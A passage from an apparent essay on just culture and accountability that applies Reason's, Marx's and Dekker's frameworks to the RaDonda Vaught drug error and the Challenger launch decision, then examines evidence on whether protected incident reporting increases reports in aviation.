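Reason wants each unsafe act judged separately, and Vaught committed at least four. She overrode the cabinet, chose the wrong drug, failed to read the label and left Murphey unwatched. Reason's first questions are easy to answer for all of these acts, because nobody accused her of meaning harm and the case against her didn't rest on intoxication.

The reckless homicide charge rested on the override. In Reason's tree, the override is a possible reckless violation if Vaught knew the limit on overrides and nurses could work within it, and a system-induced violation if they couldn't. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that the hospital had told them to because a records system upgrade was causing delays. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse and prosecution witness, confirmed the delays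 and said that nurses could use overrides to get round them.

KFF Health News reported in 2022 that Vanderbilt had never confirmed or denied that this was widespread. Vanderbilt could probably have settled the matter. It promised in its corrective plan that its medication safety officer would "continue" to review reports on overrides, so it presumably had some record of how often nurses used them.

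The cabinet's record weakens Vaught's defence a little. The pharmacist had approved the Versed ten minutes before Vaught overrode the cabinet, so she probably needed a different search term rather than an override. But a nurse used to delays had an obvious explanation for a missing drug and little reason to doubt her own search.

Choosing vecuronium from the list was a slip, and the substitution test largely excuses it. The inspectors quoted a safety article which found that the most common error with paralysing drugs was giving one by mistake in place of something else, so other competent staff had made the same kind of error. The two largest makers of drug cabinets have since changed their machines so that users must type more than two letters to search for a drug, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*.

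Vaught's failure to read the label is much harder to excuse. If she knowingly skipped the check, she broke a clear rule that took seconds to follow. If she forgot, the answer depends on whether the test asks what other nurses *would* have done or what they *could* have done. Most would have read a red cap, but a distracted nurse who is sure she is holding Versed could look at one and not take it in. One defender of Vaught, a Professor Lambert, argued that any other nurse there would have been prone to the same error, according to World Socialist Web Site (2022). Matthew Garvey, who trained and worked with her, told KFF Health News that he would have dismissed her too.

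If the panel used the word "would", it would next ask about her training. The hospital had given her a new nurse to train, so it evidently thought she was competent. The panel would then reach "possible negligent error", which is in Reason's grey area.

The last act was leaving Murphey after giving her the drug. The inspectors found nothing in the hospital's medication policies about how to monitor patients after medicating them. Vanderbilt replied that its sedation procedure already required continuous observation. The prosecutor argued that Vaught should have stayed to assess Murphey because even Versed can slow a patient's breathing. If no written guidance covered a single dose to calm someone before a scan, leaving was probably a system-induced error. If the sedation procedure applied and Vaught knew it, leaving was another violation.

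### Marx's question about the powder

Marx has written about the case himself, but the labels in this table come from applying his general definitions and not from that article.

| Act | Reason's tree | Marx's categories | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding the cabinet | System-induced or possible reckless violation | At-risk behaviour | Whether overrides were routine, and what danger she saw in them |
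| Choosing vecuronium | Blameless error | Human error | Little dispute |
| Not reading the label | Possible negligent error | Human error if she forgot, at-risk behaviour if she chose to skip it | Whether she suspected that it was the wrong drug |
| Leaving Murphey unwatched | System-induced error or a violation | At-risk behaviour | Whether the sedation procedure applied |

For Marx, any of these acts was reckless only if Vaught saw the danger and went ahead anyway. The best evidence that she did comes from the prosecutor, who told the jury that Vaught had thought it odd that the drug was a powder, according to NewsChannel 5. If the powder made her wonder whether she had the wrong drug and she injected it anyway, she was reckless.

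It seems more likely that she noticed the powder but didn't consider what it meant. She turned the vial round to find out how to mix it, which is what someone who believed it was Versed would do. The prosecutor disputed this, saying there were no mixing instructions on the back of the vial. But the inspectors who examined the vial recorded that its label did include mixing directions, though they didn't note which side the directions were on.

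Specialists have disagreed along the same lines. Barbara Olson, interviewed by the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, for *Barbara Olson on using a system of workplace justice to support safety*, saw the case mainly as human error and at-risk behaviour and found recklessness hard to see. A commentary in ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* concluded that Vaught had breached at least two of the three duties in Marx's algorithm, and that her behaviour was at-risk, reckless or both. In a panel discussion for AORN, the association of operating-room nurses, David Ring asked anyone who called Vaught reckless to say which parts of her conduct were. He was right to ask, because people who call her reckless have often treated four separate acts as one.

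The jury's verdict on the homicide charge fits Marx's definitions better than the prosecution's case does. The jurors acquitted Vaught of recklessness and convicted her of criminal negligence, which doesn't require awareness of the risk. Marx's followers would have responded to that state of mind by consoling or coaching her.

### What the family, the nurse and the hospital needed

Dekker's questions shift attention from the cabinet to the people who were hurt, first Murphey and then her family. The family needed the truth, some form of restitution and evidence that the hospital was working to prevent another death. A hospital official told the inspectors that staff had informed the family early on that a medication error had probably affected her breathing. The family also received a settlement.

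As of May 2026, though, the settlement still barred the family from speaking publicly about her death, so outsiders can't hear from them whether the hospital met their needs. Kelman (2022), in *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to three years probation*, reported that some relatives did give victim impact statements at the sentencing. Vaught apologised to them there, more than four years after the death.

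Vaught needed support and, if possible, a way back to work. The same official said the hospital tries to offer staff assistance after such events, but it dismissed her within eight days of the injection. She now runs a small sheep farm and earns $5,000 to $10,000 for each talk she gives about the case to hospitals and other industries. She told KFF Health News she knows it could look as though she is profiting from the tragedy. Dekker would probably see the talks as part of putting things right, but she has done this outside nursing and without the hospital, while the family can't tell their side.

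The hospital needed to learn from the error. It began reviewing its paralysing drugs on 19 January 2018 and took vecuronium off the override list on 1 March. CMS criticised it for not analysing all the causes the first time. After the inspection, the hospital also made nurses type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug and put stronger warnings in the cabinet.

Other hospitals could also have learned from the case, but Vanderbilt's silence kept it from them for most of a year. The anonymous informant did more for patients at those hospitals than the settlement did. A restorative process that included the family and the hospital but stayed private would also have kept the case from other hospitals.

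### Disputes about fact and disputes about principle

All three methods lead to much the same view of Vaught's wrong choice from the list, and all require someone to examine the hospital as well as the nurse. Given the evidence that she didn't recognise the danger, none of them gives a reason to imprison her. They differ most over the unread label. Reason's tree leaves room for a sanction, Marx's categories lead to consolation or coaching, and Dekker would ask what Vaught could do for the people she had hurt.

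Some of the argument is factual, and better evidence could have settled it. The hospital's records could show whether overrides were routine, and investigators could have given other Vanderbilt nurses the same vial during a simulated busy shift to see how many read the cap. What Vaught thought about the powder is also a factual question, but only she can know the answer.

No record would settle whether someone deserves punishment for failing to notice an obvious danger. A person who believes that carelessness with a patient's life is wrong in itself can accept everything Vaught said and still support the conviction. A record also wouldn't settle whether the death should count in judging her. If a colleague had read the label and stopped the injection, Vaught could not have been charged with homicide, although she would have made the same choices up to that point. According to Wikipedia's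 *RaDonda Vaught homicide case*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) accused the nursing board of "significant outcome bias" in revoking her licence.

### The case for charges, and the fear of silence

The prosecution's argument was strongest on Vaught's failure to read the label rather than her use of the override, because a nurse can read a label without equipment or extra staff, even when the computer is slow. The ICD10monitor commentary adds that nobody was pressing Vaught to get the scan done, and that people who want the protection of a just culture must take a minimum of responsibility for not bypassing safety measures. It also denies that the case will discourage honest reports.

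Most professional bodies expected the opposite. Begley (2022), in *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, speaking for American hospitals and nurse leaders, predicted a "chilling effect" on safety culture and said that prosecution discourages staff from coming forward. The American Nurses Association called the verdict a "dangerous precedent", according to NurseJournal's *RaDonda Vaught Sentenced to 3 Years Supervised Probation*. When prosecutors first brought the charges, IHI, an American institute for improving health care, said that prosecution "is not a remedy". A critical care doctor in California told Fortune (2022) that a sizeable share of nurses had already changed how they practised to protect themselves. That is one doctor's impression, and the professional bodies were making predictions, but they had a plausible reason for concern, because much of the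 prosecution's closing argument repeated what Vaught had told a state agent, including that she hadn't read the label and had noticed the powder.

In response to the case, Kentucky's legislature unanimously passed a law, in force since 2024, that gives health workers immunity for mistakes on the job. A narrower law protecting only incident reports would have helped Vaught very little, because the agent interviewed her in person in December 2018, almost a year after she reported the error to the hospital.

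## If everyone cuts the same corner under pressure, who is to blame?

If Vaught was right that nurses at Vanderbilt overrode the drug cabinet every day, a panel using the substitution test would not blame her for the override. The panel would also have to excuse every other nurse who did the same, and perhaps the managers who let it go on.

Suppose an aircraft hangar requires a second mechanic to inspect every critical bolt. Two years ago the night shift was short-staffed and an aircraft had to leave at six, so one mechanic signed for a colleague's work without looking. Nothing went wrong, others copied him, and new starters learned it as normal practice. The supervisor knew, and was pleased that flights left on time. Then a bolt comes loose in flight. The panel investigating asks whether a comparable mechanic would also have signed without looking. Everyone on the shift does, so the panel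 clears the mechanic who signed that night. The same reasoning clears the mechanic who started the habit, and the supervisor too if supervisors on other shifts also ignore unchecked signatures.

The substitution test measures only whether a person is unusual, which works well for slips. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who reached into a drawer where two vials with yellow labels and yellow caps lay side by side. One held a paralysing drug and the other the drug that reverses it. He picked the wrong one, but the patient was not harmed. His colleagues told him they had made the same error, which is strong evidence that the drawer was at fault. But they had also all known about the danger and said nothing. A panel that asked whether a colleague would have kept quiet would excuse everyone for that too, although keeping quiet was not a slip.

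The mechanics also made a choice. Because they all made the same one, replacing one of them would change little, but that doesn't make the choice acceptable.

Some versions of the test are more prone to this problem than others. NHS England's 2025 tool starts with the test, so managers could excuse a shared shortcut at the first step. Reason instead judges knowing rule-breaking mostly on a separate branch. Network Rail handles the problem best because it treats rule-breaking by a whole team as a separate case.

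### How a shortcut becomes routine

Unlike the violations Reason calls "necessary", routine short-cuts can continue after their original cause is gone. The night shift in the hangar may now have enough people to inspect every bolt and still not do it.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason notes that breaking a rule can become largely automatic, so that the person no longer consciously decides to do it. He cites Willem Albert Wagenaar, who observed that people at this stage run risks without deliberately taking them. Training people to appreciate risk does little good by then, so it has to come when they start the job. After that, supervisors on the spot are the main people who can change the habit.

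This makes blame harder to assign, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the longer a bad practice lasts, the fewer people are aware of the risk. The mechanic who first signed without looking knew he was taking a risk, but a new mechanic who learned the job from him may not realise that. A panel therefore needs to know how the practice began and who could have recognised that it broke the rule. In the hangar, the supervisor is better placed to recognise this than anyone on the shift.

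### The night before Challenger

The best-known study of how this happens is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. Rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and NASA had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident reconstructed the previous night from testimony. NASA had postponed the launch from 27 January to the next morning because of high winds. That afternoon, engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more hot gas had leaked past the first ring on that flight than on any other. The engineer Roger Boisjoly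 feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time, which he compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

- **5:45 pm, Eastern time.** Thiokol raised its concerns by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to.
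- **8:45 pm.** In a second call, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data.
- **10:30 pm.** Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that they were getting nowhere. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents, Joe Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without the engineers.
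- **11 pm.** Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. After the call, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, went on arguing for a delay. The NASA managers told him that it was not his concern.
- **About 11:30 pm.** Mulloy and Reinartz rang Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings.

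Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the joint would fail.

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Mulloy had waived an O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row. Aldrich and the senior official above him knew nothing of the constraint or the waivers.

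### Mistake or misconduct?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose Challenger because it looked like a clear case of organisational misconduct, in which managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. To test this, she compared the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report with NASA's own procedures. More than a year into the project, she found that all of these actions had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident was a "mistake, not misconduct".

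Mulloy's testimony helps explain how managers could withhold so much while believing they were following procedure. He told the Commission that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, and so he had nothing to waive. He considered the argument with Thiokol a matter for his own level of management, and thought Thiokol's final recommendation had settled it.

Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarises how it worked. Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a flight. They worked out what had gone wrong, applied a fix such as heat-resistant putty, and flew again. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to see the damage as an acceptable risk. Aldrich told the Commission that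 the booster project had stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no anomaly reports about it. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable flying at temperatures that earlier flights had covered.

The same thing happened in 2003 with a different part. Insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit its wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. At a NASA lunch, a woman in tears told Vaughan, who worked on that investigation, "I can't believe we did this again." Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that faults were so common on shuttle flights that neither foam debris nor O-ring erosion stood out as a warning.

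Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, accepts most of Vaughan's account. He agrees that blaming middle managers distracts people from the politicians and senior officials who shaped their choices. But he thinks her case against misconduct too often amounts to saying that everyone followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". A manager can follow procedure to cover a decision he knows is wrong. Meiksins also notes that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where managers excluded the engineers from the final decision. The sociologist Charles Perrow was harsher, arguing in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation, since managers with a schedule to keep had overridden engineers who told them to stop.

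Much of this disagreement disappears if each act is judged separately, as Reason recommends. Vaughan's account fits the years of flying with damaged O-rings, when nearly everyone involved accepted the damage, including people who later objected. It fits the final decision less well, because comparable people with the same data had just advised against launching, including Lund himself about two hours earlier. A panel wouldn't need to imagine a substitute who might have acted differently. Mason testified that the half-hour discussion brought out something new, that O-rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed in tests. But by Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. The managers also relied on a second O-ring as a back-up, although since 1982 NASA had officially classed the joint as having no back-up.

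### When a whole trade falls short

Courts have faced the problem of shared bad practice for much longer than safety managers. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand decided in a federal appeals court in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, and other tugs that heard it took shelter. These two had no working radio receivers.

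The tugs' owner could fairly say that most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Hand thought this was no defence. He reasoned that what people usually do is good evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole trade may be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and the courts must decide in the end what prudence requires. Some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard" is no excuse for omitting them.

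Under this principle, a jury of peers can answer only part of the question, because peers who take the same shortcut would be judging themselves. A sensible panel would ask them about normal practice but include someone from another site or profession in the decision. It could also ask whether a mechanic from a well-run hangar would have done the same, much as Reason compared the Clapham technician with a properly trained colleague. The night-shift mechanic would fail that test, though he would be largely excused if his colleagues on the shift had taught him the shortcut.

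Applying Hand's decision to individual discipline requires some care. He was deciding which company should pay for lost barges and coal, not whether to punish the tugs' captains. The captains owned the broken radios themselves because the company hadn't provided any. Hand also knew that the barges had sunk, so hindsight may have made the need for radios look more obvious than it was in 1928. His principle is safest to apply where the precaution was easy and its purpose well known, as with looking at a bolt before signing for it.

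### Judging the people who set the date

Reason's rule that each unsafe act needs its own judgement applies to managers as well as mechanics. A manager can commit an unsafe act by setting a departure time that leaves no room for inspections, ignoring a warning, or praising a shift for punctuality while knowing that it skips inspections. Nobody will examine these acts unless the investigators list them, because they happen earlier and further away than the loose bolt.

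Reinartz didn't intend harm when he decided not to tell Aldrich, so the first question is whether he knowingly broke a rule. Aldrich said that the programme required managers to bring critical problems to him, but also that Marshall apparently hadn't thought the concern important enough. If so, Reinartz misjudged how serious it was. The substitution test again has a real substitute, since his own deputy had advised him to tell Aldrich. The next question in Reason's tree is whether his training and experience were adequate. If they were, the result is "possible negligent error", a more serious verdict than any of the methods would give Boisjoly.

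Dekker gives a reason for looking at the organisation that doesn't depend on the tree. He argues that people doing safety-critical work always have a "discretionary space", where no rule or system can replace their judgement and they remain responsible for what they do. Organisations should make clear where this space begins and ends. If they hold people accountable for results without giving them the authority to choose a course of action, they create a conflict between goals that nobody can resolve fairly. Before the event, the mechanic has little discretion and no say over the departure time, but afterwards investigators treat him as having had a great deal and ask why he didn't insist on an inspection.

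Dekker adds that managers may have been caught in similar conflicts themselves. This is fair to the hangar supervisor, who may answer to someone who counts late departures. But if every manager can point to the one above, nobody ends up responsible. A panel can avoid that by asking at each level what the person knew and whether they could have changed the date, added staff or reported the problem. The supervisor couldn't move the departure time, but he could have told his boss that the inspections weren't happening.

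### How far does pressure excuse?

Reason, Marx and Dekker don't grade the kinds of pressure people work under, and NHS England covers them only with a general question about mitigating circumstances. These pressures differ enough that a panel should distinguish between them. The judgements below are a reasonable starting point for the hangar.

| Pressure | Example | How far it excuses the mechanic | What it means for the manager |
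|---|---|---|---|
| Order | "Sign for it and let it go" | A good deal, unless the danger was obvious | The manager made the decision |
| Implied threat | "People who delay flights don't last here" | Partly, and more if he had good reason to believe it | The threat is an act to judge, even if nobody mentioned inspections |
| Incentive | A bonus for every punctual departure | Little, because he could have gone without it | Someone should have foreseen the effect on inspections |
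| Haste | The aircraft is late and everyone is rushing | Much for a slip, little for a choice | Who set the time, and did anyone ask for more? |

Cases involving haste need the most care. A tired mechanic who misses a loose bolt has made an error that hurrying makes more likely, while one who decides not to look has chosen to save time at someone else's risk. Network Rail treats reckless rule-breaking for personal benefit like sabotage, but bonuses complicate this because they make the worker's benefit and the employer's the same. Incentives can also affect a whole company. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX, which later contributed to fatal crashes.

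People disagree about which kind of pressure was present. McDonald testified that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data after NASA rejected the recommendation, which sounds close to an order. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break itself. He admitted he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch, but said he was objecting to a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. Mason said such remarks made little difference to him. On this evidence, nobody gave an order. Thiokol's managers faced an unhappy customer, which is real pressure, but they were senior executives with a clear right to say no, and Hardy had told them NASA would accept a refusal.

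That right matters when deciding whether a professional should have refused. The duty to refuse is strongest for someone who understands a serious danger to other people, whose approval the work needs, and who can refuse without extraordinary sacrifice. Lund met these conditions better than anyone else on the call. He was there to give an engineering judgement, and Mason invited him to stop giving it with his remark about hats. A junior engineer who has objected clearly and lost the argument has usually done most of what anyone can ask. Under the code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers must also notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if someone overrules them in circumstances that endanger life or property.

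Boisjoly didn't go outside the company that night. He told the Commission that he respected management's right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, and that he had done all he could to stop the launch. McDonald went further. He argued with NASA's managers directly and later told the Commission about the telephone conference, according to the Online Ethics Center. It would be harsh to blame Boisjoly for not doing the same, since he had only a few hours, no access to Aldrich and no proof.

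### The authority to stop

Many hazardous industries try to prevent this problem with stop-work authority, a rule that any worker may halt a job they believe is dangerous without being punished for it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers, the American offshore regulator required oil and gas operators to adopt such a policy. The rule widens Dekker's discretionary space before the event. It also weakens pressure as an excuse, because workers who could have stopped the job can't easily claim that they had no choice.

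The authority to stop work has limits. The offshore rule covers imminent danger, such as gas escaping on a rig, and a missing inspection or test rarely seems imminent. Workers must also believe that they won't be punished for using the authority, and a contractor's employee may doubt that more than a permanent one. If managers announce the policy but quietly resent anyone who uses it, they have only given themselves a new reason to blame workers who kept going. An organisation can check for this by looking at how often people stop work and what happens to them afterwards. If nobody has stopped work in a busy year, either the work is remarkably safe or people don't believe they can stop it without being punished.

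Thiokol effectively had stop-work authority over Challenger, because Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice. Its managers gave up that authority in half an hour. A rule that made stopping the default would have been harder to bypass, because NASA would have needed the engineers to state that the joint was safe in the cold. Instead, Reinartz asked for objections and took silence as agreement, though the group included engineers whose bosses had just overruled them.

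## Does a just culture lead to more reports, fairer treatment or fewer accidents?

Thiokol's engineers objected, and their managers overruled them. Much of the argument for a just culture concerns people who stay silent because speaking up would mean admitting to something their employer might punish. Reason, Marx and Dekker all expect these people to share what they know if they are treated more fairly. Airlines, hospitals and air traffic services have tried just culture for decades, and a few have measured the results.

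### Promises to pilots and controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets pilots report their own rule-breaking to NASA instead of to the FAA. Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) remove the pilot's identity from the report. The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets the conditions described earlier, such as reporting within ten days. The FAA reasons that a pilot who reports has "a constructive attitude", which makes future violations less likely.

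ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason put the later figure at about 650 a week, and the total for 1995 at over 30,000, roughly six times the early rate. He concludes that the formula "appears to work". It certainly attracts reports, but the figures aren't adjusted for growth in air traffic, and Reason gives no count from a similar scheme without the waiver. The waiver also gives pilots a selfish motive to report. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed him at the wrong altitude can file a report to protect himself, and the FAA might have learned of that error anyway.

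British Airways required its crews to report safety-related events under their own names, and told them that it would not normally discipline anyone as a result. The reporting rate more than tripled between 1990, when the airline's safety information system began, and 1995. If reporting was compulsory from the start, crews must have left many events unreported at first. In 1992 the airline added a voluntary, confidential questionnaire about human factors, which received 550 usable responses in its first year.

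Reason lists five things that make a reporting scheme succeed: protection from discipline, confidentiality, separation between the people who collect reports and the people who punish, quick feedback, and an easy form. When a scheme offers several of these at once, we can't tell how much protection from discipline achieved on its own. Reason also relied heavily on Sheryl Chappell of NASA and Mike O'Leary of British Airways, who had each been closely involved in designing and managing the scheme they described.

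In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers didn't report incidents. A parliamentary committee took an interest, and Denmark changed its law. Controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after the change, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, regulators and unions.

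Reports rose sixtyfold in a year, far too much for traffic or bad luck to explain, so the new rules almost certainly caused the increase. They protect controllers who report within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. They also make it an offence for anyone to reveal a reporter's identity or for a controller to fail to report. Immunity and a duty to report might work much better together than either would alone, but we can't separate their effects using the Danish figure. The figure came from Peter Majgard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the air traffic service that runs the scheme, who also contributed to GAIN's guide.

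### The Dutch controllers

Most of the evidence that punishment discourages reporting is a single figure, a 50 per cent fall in reports after prosecutors charged three Dutch air traffic controllers. Dekker cites it in his 2008 paper, and it has spread widely since.

On 10 December 1998, in low visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their take-off when they saw a Boeing 747 under tow crossing the runway ahead of them. Nobody was hurt. *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, a summary of the case, reports that an assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, the buttons on a new panel were ambiguous, and the trainee controller's coach was also working as supervisor. In August 2001 a court acquitted the assistant and sentenced the trainee and the coach to a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In September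 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

Dekker took the figure from a 2002 work by Ruitenberg, presumably Bert Ruitenberg, whom GAIN lists as a reviewer from the international federation of controllers' associations. Moxon, reporting on a Brussels workshop for Flight International, attributes the same figure to EUROCONTROL and quotes Eric Kroese, then head of the Dutch air traffic service LVNL: "We are still suffering because of it." A later Flight International item names LVNL as the source. The figure therefore appears to have started with LVNL, the controllers' employer, and spread through their federation and EUROCONTROL. These accounts include no yearly counts from any of the three.

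The accounts also disagree about when reporting fell. Flight International dates the fall from the prosecution in 2000, while the case summary describes a decline over the years of the proceedings. LVNL (2024), in a description of its own good practice, says that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. Ruitenberg was already citing the fall in 2002, so it had probably begun while the case was still in the courts. If so, the threat of a trial was enough to reduce reporting, which would fit with the light penalties.

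LVNL and the controllers wanted legal protection, and the fall in reports helped them get it. The figure may still be right, since LVNL had the records and says it could demonstrate the effect numerically to the government and the European Commission. But this is a single case. Erik Merckx, EUROCONTROL's head of safety enhancement, said at the time that reporting had not fallen in the same way across Europe, and in 2024 LVNL still called its case one of the only ones reported. Air traffic services whose reports held steady after a prosecution would have had little reason to announce it.

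*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code and Safety Reporting* (Houtman, 2009) looks for a wider pattern in 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, with participants including pilots, controllers, police, prosecutors and judges. Houtman concluded that people had become less willing to report "in some fields" as prosecutors used the criminal law more forcefully. He had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before moving to Dutch air traffic control, and Dekker supervised the thesis. His conclusion rests mainly on what people told him, though the thesis also charts reports at one airline where an accident led to a prosecution.

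He found that pilots and controllers were generally willing to talk to the police without a lawyer, even to the point of incriminating themselves. A 28-year-old trainee instructor told him that she would describe a collision honestly, and was appalled to hear that her account could lead to her arrest. Because people can't fear a law they have never heard of, a well-known prosecution in a small profession, such as the Dutch controllers' case, may do more damage than a harsh statute that nobody has used.

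The Netherlands later agreed not to prosecute people for unintentional, non-negligent violations that the authorities learn of only through mandatory reports. Prosecutors, the government's incident bureau and the industry meet four times a year to discuss actual cases, including doubtful ones. LVNL says there have been no prosecutions in commercial aviation for more than ten years and that its reporting culture is now "excellent", though it gives no figures for the reporting culture either.

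### What a rise in reports can mean

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report, so a rise could come from an increase in either. GAIN's guide advises that few reports don't prove an operation safe, that more reports don't show it getting worse, and that any increase is a healthy sign. This is good advice for an organisation that has been receiving almost no reports. Its drawback as a test of whether a just culture works is that any rise counts as success.

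Supporters also interpret falls in reports in two ways. Reason says that reports of severe and high-risk incidents at British Airways fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995, and treats this as a sign of success. At Schiphol, everyone took a fall in reports as a sign that people were keeping quiet. Both interpretations may be right, because British Airways crews were filing more reports overall while serious ones became rarer. But the airline's own staff presumably graded the risk, and the fall between those two half-years may be partly due to chance.

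An independent count would settle such questions. British Airways made one by scanning its aircraft's flight data recorders for events outside safe limits, without identifying crews to management. If crews reported twice as many dangerous approaches as before while the recorders showed the same number, the crews had become more open. If both counts fell, the flying had probably improved. A hospital could make a similar check by comparing a random sample of patient records with its incident reports.

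Reports also do no good if nobody acts on them. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe air traffic controllers whose main radio system kept failing, leaving them unable to speak to aircraft in flight. The controllers reported every fault and asked for traffic to stop. Their managers reduced it but kept it going, and the controllers' fear and resentment lasted even after engineers had solved the problem. That organisation was doing well by its reporting figures. Dutch military flight crews complained for five years that sleeping in tents on exercises was exhausting them, and then heard that their careers would suffer if they didn't drop the subject.

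### Do different judges reach the same verdict?

A just culture can hardly be fair if workers are coached at one site and dismissed at another for the same act. Participants in the Spanish video study matched the researchers' classification less than half the time, but trained staff in one organisation might match it more often.

Cromie, in *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, a set of slides from Trinity College Dublin, reports on staff at a single aviation maintenance company with sites in Europe and North America. One of the slides' scenarios concerns George, a junior technician who used an unapproved tool and damaged a part, at a cost of $200,000. The slides ask what discipline he deserves, on a scale from none to dismissal, and then add some facts:

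- The company stocked only one of the correct tools, because it was expensive.
- Another unit was using it, and George would have had to wait an hour.
- George had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved tool.
- His manager's last words to him were that the task had "better be done when I get back".
- That morning his doctor had written to say that a small lump on his head needed further tests.

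Cromie concluded that staff reasoned in line with a just culture, but that the level of discipline they started from varied with their site, region, role and experience. Operational staff were more punitive than managers, newer employees more so than long-serving ones, and North Americans more so than Europeans. The slides give the direction of these differences but not their size.

The operational staff were stricter than the managers, so an accused technician who expects leniency from a jury of peers may not get it. Reason wants peers on the panel because they know how people really do the job, and Dekker worries that managers will find it convenient to blame a worker. Cromie's result doesn't show that the operational staff were wrong. They may have been stricter because they would have to work beside George or fly in the aircraft he mended.

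Cromie also thinks the decision begins well before anyone opens a decision tree, when somebody treats an event as possibly culpable and chooses what to find out. His example is Francisco Garzón, whose train derailed near Santiago de Compostela in 2013. Garzón had been travelling at twice the speed limit and talking on the phone, and had reportedly boasted of his speeds. Four days after the crash, the authorities charged him with 79 counts of homicide. The speeds he had boasted of were permitted on high-speed lines, and his caller was the railway's own inspector. The last call lasted 1 minute 42 seconds, long enough for the train to cover more than 5.5 km. Prosecutors charged the rail infrastructure company's safety director only in 2017, over the lack of equipment that would have slowed the train. A panel with only the early facts could follow Reason's chart correctly and still judge Garzón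 more harshly than a panel with all of them.

In *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, Schuit, who worked for an airline, and Scott (2021) used interviews and surveys at several airlines. They found that pilots and managers saw decisions about culpability differently, including where the line falls between blameless error and culpable conduct and what would happen if the airline introduced more consequences. Dekker reports a similar divide between American doctors and nurses. The difference matters for reporting because pilots decide whether to file a report based on what they expect managers to do.

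Some schemes for classifying accidents do produce consistent answers. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) recruited 125 safety professionals from workshops on HFACS, a widely used system for sorting the causes of accidents, who between them classified 95 causes from real events. The researchers judged the system reliable both between people and when the same person classified a cause again, with slightly better agreement in the second case. Two of them, Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell, developed HFACS and so were assessing their own system, but other researchers can easily repeat a test of agreement.

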